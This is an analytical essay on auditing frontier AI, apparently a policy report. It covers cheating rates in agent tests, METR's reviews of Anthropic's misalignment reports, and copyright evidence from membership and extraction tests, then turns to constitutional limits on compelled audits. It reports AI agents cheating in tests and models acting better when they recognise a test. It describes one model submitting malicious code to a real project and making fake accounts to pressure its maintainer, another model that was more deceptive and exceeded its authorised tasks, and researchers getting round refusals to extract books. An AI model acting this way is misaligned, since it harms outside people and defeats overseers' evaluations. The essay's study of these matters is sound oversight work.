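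Tests like these go out of date quickly. No model beat AISI's previous benchmark, a small and weakly defended network, until April 2026. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI then built harder ones and expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Running such tests many times is also expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so three million runs would cost about $500 million.

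An auditor who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs a hard test that the model fails, and such tests are running out. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

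Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in February. Its tests of automated research had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### Cheating, and behaving well for the examiner

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, compared how often AI agents cheat. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

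A gap that wide is useful to anyone choosing between models. The rates are less useful for predicting how often a model will cheat in practice, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents, and ordinary tasks may lead to more or less cheating. If the 0.8 percent rate did hold in practice and Halden's customers gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 tasks a day, it would cheat on about eight of them.

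Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A second model reads the record of each run and flags suspicious actions. AISI compared these flags with examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but the second model may still miss some, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not only on its raw ability. This is good news for auditors because a developer can probably fix a fault that comes from training.

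Cheating in a test can also affect people outside it. During a test of Mythos 5, AISI asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. According to AISI's October account, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but no harm resulted. Nine in 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. At that rate, an auditor who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 percent chance of missing this behaviour.

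Models can sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Repeating the test would not solve the problem, because every run would have the same bias.

Internal tests can nevertheless change what a company does. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could shelve the model for missing its standards without having to prove that the model would hurt anyone.

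After its release in November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the model's training may have happened to resemble Gray Swan's scenarios more closely than it resembled ordinary work. Outsiders could not tell from the score which explanation was right.

### METR's October review

METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report is the closest thing so far to the judgment a licensed auditor would make. That part covered misalignment, meaning aims that the developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

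Anthropic supports that rating with eight linked claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low. It also argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. As evidence, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the safeguards that would limit the damage, and whether the company has considered the right dangers.

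Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "likely" to stop a catastrophe caused by known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to stop one caused by hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. If "very unlikely" means a 2 percent chance that such hidden misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 percent chance that the safeguards would stop it, then there is a 0.8 percent chance that it exists and the safeguards would not stop it. If the same words mean 5 percent and 50 percent, the chance is 2.5 percent, about three times as high.

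Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic has since promised. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

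METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version made the monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had also agreed with the company's overall rating, then "very low", but found some of the supporting claims weak.

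Jurkovic and colleagues called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is probably the more damaging criticism. Suppose a method rates 95 percent of safe models "low", but also 60 percent of dangerous ones. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that a model was dangerous would still see a chance of about 6.6 percent after a "low" rating.

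The reassurance from limited abilities is also short-lived. The review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and a more capable model would need a new argument. AISI's results concern a different company and a different danger, but they show how quickly a limit can disappear. At some point an auditor will have to rely on safeguards and alignment training instead, and METR found the evidence for those inadequate.

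### Can an auditor weigh the benefits against the risk?

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer has done enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, Halden's next model has an expected benefit of $20 billion in a year. An auditor with evidence like METR's might conclude that the chance of a catastrophe in that year is between 0.01 percent and 2 percent.

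If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is between $10 million and $2 billion, and Halden passes easily. If it were a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the expected loss would be between $1 billion and $200 billion. The $20 billion benefit falls inside that range, so the auditor can't say whether Halden passes. The result depends heavily on which catastrophe the auditor assumes, and no test of the model can settle that. A test also can't confirm the $20 billion benefit, because it is a forecast.

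More testing would not narrow the range enough. With $10 trillion at stake, Halden passes only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.2 percent. If customers use the model a billion times in the year and any use could set off the catastrophe, the failure rate has to be below about two in a trillion. The auditor would need 1.5 trillion runs without a failure to show a rate that low, even if every run were independent and realistic. The only practical way to support such a small number is to argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities or that some barrier would stop it.

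An auditor could therefore certify a model that clearly lacks dangerous abilities. But the Act requires this assessment only of the largest developers, whose models are the least likely to fit that description. For those models, the certificate would mostly record the auditor's opinion, and the evidence would not support the word "ensure". The Under Secretary could make different auditors' findings easier to compare by specifying which catastrophes to consider, how small a chance is acceptable and what evidence an auditor needs, but the estimates would remain very uncertain.

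### Finding faults without proving safety

Supporters of audits can reply that finding a defect is useful even when no one can guarantee safety, as when a building inspector finds a cracked beam. METR could not determine how dangerous Anthropic's models were, but it found that they had plausibly crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. Halden's engineers could act on a finding like that before anyone calculated the probability of a catastrophe.

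Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover faults. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR found a set of records that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then ran an automated scan of about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

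Auditors could miss an incident, as happened in the first search, if they searched only the records that the developer thought relevant. They should check how the developer chose those records before they trust a search that finds no incidents.

Some faults leave clear evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers. The company changed a past risk rating as a result. An annual compliance audit might have caught the gap sooner by comparing the safeguards the company promised with those it was running.

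This reply strongly supports compliance audits and having licensed auditors report faults, but it gives weaker support to the judgment that benefits outweigh risk. Instead of asking for that judgment, Congress could ask the licensed auditor to report which faults it found, which attacks it tried and which dangers it could not rule out. The water utility could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the model against pump controllers.

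## What tests and records can show about copyright

If the novelist sued Halden, her case could raise four separate questions:

1. Did Halden get its copy of her book lawfully?
2. Was it fair use to train a model on the book?
3. Do the finished weights contain a copy of it?
4. Do the chatbot's answers copy it?

A court can reach a different answer on each question. Her evidence has to address the specific question, because proof that Halden trained on her book doesn't show whether Halden paid for it.

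### How the developer got the book

Developers have paid the most money so far over the first question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors accused Anthropic of copying millions of books to train its Claude models. The company had bought and scanned some of the books and pirated others. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). The law firm McDermott calls this a split decision that separates the piracy from the training.

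Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works from the pirate sites LibGen and PiLiMi, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved it on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections, as Pawlak (2026) reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery in a copyright suit and notes that several appeals followed.

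To share in the settlement, an author needed a book among the files Anthropic had downloaded, but did not have to show that Claude could reproduce it. Alsup had ruled that training was fair use, so proof of training alone would have earned the author nothing, while each listed book brought about $3,000 before lawyers' fees. If Halden had pirated the four of the novelist's books that it holds, and she had registered them, a similar settlement would bring in about $12,000, which she might have to split with her publisher.

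Thirteen authors are suing Meta in a related case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta got their books from pirate sites through a torrenting network, according to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. People who download a file through such a network usually upload pieces of it at the same time, and the authors say Meta distributed their books this way. Judge Vince Chhabria won't hear the main motions on that claim until 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). The weights of Meta's models can't show what its computers uploaded, though network logs might.

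### Whether the training was fair use

Courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in June 2025, two days after Judge Alsup's ruling, but on narrow grounds. He wrote that the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and had not built a record to support the right one. He expected that training without permission would often be illegal in other cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) explains that the result could have been different with better evidence of market dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written books take sales from human authors.

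To prove dilution, the novelist would need sales figures and an economist more than access to Halden's model. Halden's internal messages might also help her. According to the US Copyright Office, Meta tried to license books from publishers and gave up because it was harder than expected. An author could use a fact like that to argue that a market for training licences existed and could be harmed.

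In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. Many of the questions came from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that its editors write. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also held that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

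The proof of copying came entirely from documents. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the questions in the memos and with the court opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them were copied. Ross's search engine returned only passages from court opinions, so an outsider could have queried it for years without seeing a headnote. A right to test the product would therefore not have helped Thomson Reuters.

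The appeals court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but lawyers expect other litigants to test how far its reasoning goes, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. An obvious place to do so is the combined case against OpenAI in New York, where OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Judge Stein for summary judgment. In a brief supporting the copyright owners, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training isn't transformative, that licensing markets for it already exist, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If Stein agrees with that last point, records of how OpenAI got its books will bear on the second question as well as the first. American courts had not settled the matter in early November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

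### Whether the weights contain a copy

Courts in Germany and Britain have reached opposite results on the third question. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court held that both the lyrics in the chatbot's answers and those memorised in the model could be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026 (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

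The same month, the High Court in London mostly rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training for jurisdictional reasons, leaving the argument that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. Judge Joanna Smith found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are only the product of patterns learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

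Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Smith accepted that no court had considered the point before and that it might affect software in general. There seems to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

The two courts applied different laws and also had different evidence. GEMA could show that simple prompts produced the lyrics. A model can memorise one song and retain only general patterns from another, so a finding that "the weights contain copies" or "the weights contain no copies" is probably too broad. A court would do better to ask about each work separately.

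*Bartz* and *Kadrey* dealt mainly with training and outputs, so there is still little American law on whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it has memorised. The question matters most to developers that publish their weights, because each download might count as distributing a copy of those works.

The fourth question is whether a particular answer is a copy. If Halden's chatbot recites a chapter to a customer, that answer is a copy even if a court thinks the weights are not. A plot summary in new words usually isn't a copy. Halden can also change the chatbot's answers overnight by adding a filter, without changing the weights.

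### Why the weights don't show who paid

Training adjusts the weights to fit the text of a file, regardless of whether the file was bought. If Halden trained two models in exactly the same way, one on a purchased copy of the novel and the other on a pirated copy with identical text, the two sets of weights would be identical, so no test of the models could show which one was trained on the pirated copy.

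Pirated text isn't always identical to the original, though. Scanning a printed book may turn "modern" into "modem". If Halden's model repeated several mistakes found only in one pirate edition, the novelist would have a good clue that it was trained on that text. But developers usually clean their data before training, which may remove such mistakes. The mistakes also wouldn't show that Halden visited the pirate site, because a fan might have posted the pirated chapters on an ordinary web page that Halden's crawler copied.

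A book that Halden downloaded but never used for training would have no effect on the model's weights, though Halden might still owe the author money for the download.

### Membership tests

A membership test is meant to show that a particular text was in a model's training data. Most versions start from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. For each token, the tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token and drops the minus sign. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of about 0.7, and 5 percent gives about 3. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and training on the text tends to lower that loss.

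A low loss by itself means little, since a novel full of familiar phrases is easy to predict even for a model that has never processed it. The tester therefore needs to compare two numbers:

score = expected loss if the work had been absent − actual loss

Suppose Halden's model has a loss of 2.7 on the novel. The tester trains a group of similar models without the novel, and their losses on it average 2.8. The score is the difference, 0.1. If the other models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, about one unused book in six would score at least that high by chance, so the score is only weak evidence that Halden's model was trained on the novel.

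The false positive rate, the share of unused works that a test wrongly reports as used, matters a great deal when an auditor checks a whole catalogue. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 works, of which Halden used 1,000, with a test that catches 5 percent of the used works and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. The test would correctly identify about 50 used works and wrongly report about 90 unused ones.

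| | Halden used it | Halden didn't use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports a hit | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Test reports nothing | 950 | 8,910 | 9,860 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 140 hits, or 36 percent, are correct. For 95 percent of the hits to be correct, the auditor would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.03 percent, assuming the test caught no more works than before. The auditor also learns almost nothing from a clean result, since a work that had a 10 percent chance of being in the training data before the test still has a 9.6 percent chance afterward.

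If Halden used half of the 10,000 works, the same test would produce 250 correct hits and 50 false ones, so a hit would be much more trustworthy. An auditor therefore can't tell how far to trust a hit without knowing roughly how many of the works Halden used, and the audit was meant to find out which ones it used.

### How well membership tests work

Early research had little success in detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that several tests, tried on models with publicly known training data, barely beat random guessing in most settings. One reason is that developers train on so much text, and repeat most of it so few times, that a single document has little effect on the weights. Used and unused texts are also hard to tell apart, because an unused article may share long phrases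 with a used one.

Some tests of whether a model was trained on a text had seemed to work well, but Duan and colleagues found that they were often detecting other differences between the used and unused texts. For example, if the unused texts all come from after the model's training ended, they mention newer people and events, so a test can separate them from the older texts without detecting training at all.

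Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a much more expensive test. They trained many reference models, with and without particular texts, to estimate how the loss should behave in each case. The test beat guessing, but in practical settings its AUC, the chance that it scores a random text used in training above a random unused one, stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Their largest models had about 1 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and few copyright owners could afford to repeat the test at Halden's scale.

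*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) makes a deeper objection. To use a hit as proof, the novelist must know how often the test would give one if Halden had not used her book. Measuring this properly would mean retraining Halden's model in the same way and on the same data, but without the book. Hayes and colleagues could measure their error rates because they controlled the training, but the novelist has only the finished model. She could test other novels that Halden didn't use, but she would first need to know which ones those are, and they might differ from hers in ways that change the result.

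This is a strong objection to using a membership test as the main proof in court. It matters less if an auditor uses the test only to decide which of 10,000 titles to look up first in the training records, since the auditor will find the false hits there.

### Testing a collection, or planting a marker

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) proposes testing many works together. A signal too weak to show whether a model was trained on one article can become clear when averaged over thousands. Suppose training shifts each article's score by only a tenth of the normal variation between articles. Across 1,000 independent articles, the average would move by about 3.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

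A newspaper could use this method much more easily than the novelist. She has six books, and although she could cut them into thousands of passages, passages from the same book aren't independent. Both would also need comparable texts that Halden certainly didn't use. Unpublished drafts are the natural choice, but they may be harder to predict than the finished versions because nobody has edited them. Averaging would then make this irrelevant difference look like very strong evidence.

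Zhang and colleagues prefer markers that the copyright owner plants in advance. Before publishing, the owner generates 1,000 random strings of text, picks one at random to insert into the work, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, a tester measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer never trained on the published string, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, so the owner knows the test's false positive rate without having to retrain a model.

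A marker works only if the model memorizes it. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted marker strings in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Medium-length strings repeated 100 times were undetectable, while longer ones repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. A news site might hide a string in the code of thousands of pages, but a developer's software for removing duplicates could delete it. A novelist can't practically repeat a nonsense sentence 1,000 times in a book, and markers can't protect books that are already on sale.

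### Extraction tests

An extraction test checks whether a model can reproduce a work from its training data. Testers usually give the model 50 tokens (about 37 words) from the work and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. A long, distinctive match is much stronger evidence than a low loss that the model was trained on the work, because the model would be extremely unlikely to produce such a match by coincidence.

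A language model usually chooses among likely tokens partly at random, so one attempt may fail where another succeeds. If each attempt reproduces a passage with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 1 percent chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, by the same arithmetic as the 300 clean runs in a safety audit. A report that a model "didn't reproduce the book" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the number of attempts.

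An auditor with the weights or the model's token probabilities can often calculate *p* without repeated attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99 percent, it will produce the whole passage about 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, it will do so about 0.5 percent of the time. Both passages have affected the weights, but an ordinary customer would probably only ever see the one at 99 percent.

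The probability that a chatbot will produce a passage also matters in court. If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing it, a million customer requests will produce it about 100 times. A judge might treat that passage differently from one that appears only after a researcher spends a week trying to get it.

### What researchers have recovered

Models that anyone can download are the easiest to test. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 such models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given that book's first few words, it produced almost the entire text.

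These results show that the strength of extraction evidence depends heavily on who the plaintiff is. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* noted the authors' lack of compelling evidence of a model reproducing their works. *Kadrey* concerned Llama, and J. K. Rowling could have brought the court a much stronger extraction test against one of Meta's models than most of the thirteen plaintiffs probably could.

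Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives their main results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the longest passage they recovered from two other books.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest *Harry Potter* passage | Longest passage from *The Hobbit* | Longest passage from *A Game of Thrones* |
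|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 8,835 words | 1,091 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 571 words | 138 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 1,816 words | 836 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 205 words | None |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so these aren't typical books. In most experiments with books still under copyright, they recovered 10 percent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States.

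A model can copy a lot of text even when it reproduces only a small percentage of a book. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. A court would probably care more about the word count than the percentage.

The developers had safeguards against this kind of copying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused to continue the books, and the researchers had to get around those refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. A developer could argue that it shouldn't be held responsible for text that appears only after someone bypasses its safeguards. That argument is stronger on the fourth question than on the third, because refusing to output text doesn't remove it from the weights.

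The models are also more than a year old, and the 2025 figures don't show whether their successors reproduce more or less text.

### When a match proves too little

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, warns that people planning copyright suits want to rely on a study whose measure is faulty. The study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that modified versions of leading models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. It got this figure by counting every match of five or more consecutive words across 100 generated texts for each excerpt of the book.

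A five-word match is far below the usual standard of about 37 words, and a phrase such as "Two cups on the table" could appear in any number of novels. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could assemble a matching phrase from the names and events in the summary. By this measure, a model had memorised 20 to 51 percent of a book in 24 of the study's 243 results, although no answer in those results matched its source excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

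The study found some real copying, including a continuous passage of about 460 words. But Cooper could not tell how much of the headline figure was false, because the study had not run the same procedure on books that the models couldn't have memorised, such as those published after training ended. This check is called a negative control. Another of the study's experiments suggests that the false share may be large. When the researchers modified GPT-4o using made-up stories instead of real novels, the measure still gave 19.4 percent for *The Handmaid's Tale*, even though the study described extraction in that experiment as "near-zero".

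Ahmed and colleagues included a negative control, a novel published in July 2025. Their test failed on it for all four models, as it should have. An auditor's report should give the results of a similar control next to any result for the novelist's books.

Even a perfect extraction test doesn't prove that the chatbot reduces the book's sales. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, and few readers would pay that for an imperfect copy of a book they could buy for far less. The same experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, but produced only about three-quarters of the text. Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the weights, from extraction, which is a fact about the outputs. Whether an output can replace the original in the market is a separate question that a tester can't answer by counting matching words.

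A match also doesn't always show that the developer trained on the whole book. If Halden's model recites a famous opening paragraph, it may have learned the paragraph from reviews and school essays. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data, except where they recovered almost the whole book. The name of a minor character, which first made the novelist suspicious, is even weaker evidence.

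### When a test finds nothing

Failing to extract a book from a model doesn't prove that the developer never trained on it, as *Kadrey* shows. Meta had trained its models on datasets containing the thirteen authors' books, yet the authors couldn't show that the models produced substantial parts of them. According to the US Copyright Office, Meta had also trained the models further to limit how much memorised text they would output.

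A test can fail to extract text from a book even if the developer trained the model on it. The model may have learned from the book without memorising any long passage. It may have memorised a chapter that the tester didn't try, or a filter may have blocked the answer. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers recovered more of the book when they tested it chapter by chapter, so the first result reflected their method as well as the model.

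Suppose the novelist puts the chance that Halden used her book at 50 percent, and expects a test to recover a long passage from one in ten of the books Halden used. If the test recovers nothing from her book, the chance that Halden used it falls only to about 47 percent.

### What reliable records add

A membership test can only estimate whether a model was trained on a novel. An auditor with a file list can search for the novel in seconds. If it is listed and a training log shows that Halden used that file, nobody has to estimate what the model's loss on the novel would have been without training on it.

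| Evidence | How Halden got the book | Fair use | Copy in the weights | Infringing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test | No help | Hints that Halden used the book | No help by itself | No help |
| Extraction test | Rarely, through distinctive errors | Helps if the output could replace the book | Strong evidence for the passages it recovers | Shows what the model can produce |
| Customer conversations | No help | Help show the effect on the market | Help if they contain long recitations | Show what the model did produce |
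| File lists and training logs | Sometimes name the source | Show what Halden used and how much | Show only that Halden trained on the book | No help |
| Receipts and download logs | Best evidence | May help if piracy counts against Halden | No help | No help |
| Internal messages and licensing talks | May show who approved the download and why | Often important | Little help | May show that staff knew of a problem |

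Records can't replace tests on the third and fourth questions. Halden's files might prove that it trained on all six of the novelist's books, but she would still have to test the model to find out whether it had memorised any of them. Records wouldn't settle fair use either, and neither would the TRAIN Act's presumption of copying.

The records also have to be complete. A list of titles can miss a book with a misspelled name or a chapter that was collected in a web crawl, so an auditor should search the training text for distinctive passages from the novel. The auditor would also need the logs of files that Halden downloaded and later deleted, because in a case like *Bartz* the deleted files could matter as much to an author as the files Halden kept.

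Testing the model can help catch an incomplete list. The auditor could choose 500 popular books that are missing from Halden's records and try to extract each one. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the records were complete, for the reasons above. But if the model reproduced long stretches of three of the books, Halden would have to explain where the text came from. The source might be pages in its web crawl, which the auditor could check, or a whole collection of books that Halden left out of its records.

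## Whether the Constitution permits compelled audits

Any right to read Halden's records or test its model must fall within the Constitution's limits on Congress. No court has ruled on a federal right to audit AI models, so lawyers have to use cases about junkyards, hotels, pesticides and racehorses to predict how courts would rule on the bills. A developer could object that an audit is an unreasonable search, that it takes trade secrets without payment, that it forces the company to speak, or that it gives private people government power without proper procedures.

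### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects a company's premises and papers as well as a person's home. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency asked to search an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the agency can get such a warrant without suspecting a violation if it shows a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan. A plan to test every AI model above the computing threshold would probably qualify.

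The Supreme Court relaxes the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can't expect much privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers without a warrant inspected a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need inspections without warrants to make its rules work, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

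*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the most relevant case for AI because it concerned records. Los Angeles made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because hotelkeepers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The city could easily have fixed the rule by letting officers issue subpoenas without any evidence of wrongdoing, as long as hotels could challenge them before risking a penalty.

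The Court also said in *Patel* that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development would be hard to add to that list today, since no federal statute licenses developers or provides for regular inspections. But an industry doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which allowed mine inspections without warrants, the Court observed that requiring one would exempt new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. A company whose model can hack a water utility resembles a nuclear operator more than a hotel. If Congress passed a detailed inspection law, judges might eventually treat AI development as closely regulated, but the first developer to sue would have a good chance of persuading them not to.

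The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has much the same defect as the Los Angeles rule. Halden would face daily fines for refusing the Energy Department's demands, but the bill sets out no way to contest a demand first.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, is somewhat safer. The Attorney General would have to sue to enforce an auditor's right of access, so a judge would hear Halden's objection before Halden paid anything. In the mining case, the Court counted a similar arrangement in the law's favour. But penalties of up to $1 million a day could build up from the day of the refusal, and the bill has no procedure for testing a demand in advance. If Halden refused in good faith and lost in court 90 days later, it could owe $90 million. That risk would lead most companies to comply even if they thought the demand was unlawful.

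### Whether a private auditor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it, so Halden would have to show that its licensed auditor was acting for the government. It would probably succeed. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court held that private railways acted for the government when they tested workers for drugs and alcohol under federal rules, including some tests that the rules allowed but did not require. The FRONTIER Act would require the audit, define its subject, license the auditor and send the report to a federal official.

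Supporters could answer that Halden would choose the auditor, sign a contract with it and set security rules, much as a listed company does with the accountants securities law requires it to hire. A judge might accept this, but Congress could avoid the argument by giving Halden a quick way to challenge a demand.

A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so Halden couldn't withhold its records on that ground. But an engineer being interviewed could refuse to answer a question if the answer might expose the engineer to prosecution.

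### The comparison with drug factories

Congress has handled a similar problem with inspections of drug factories. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. At a factory that makes prescription drugs, they may also read records that bear on whether the drugs meet legal standards, but the law puts financial data, prices and much research data off limits. Before leaving, they give the company a written list of problems. It is a crime for an inspector to reveal a trade secret or for a company to refuse an inspection. Since 2012, the law has also treated drugs from a factory that refuses inspection as adulterated, so the company can't sell them.

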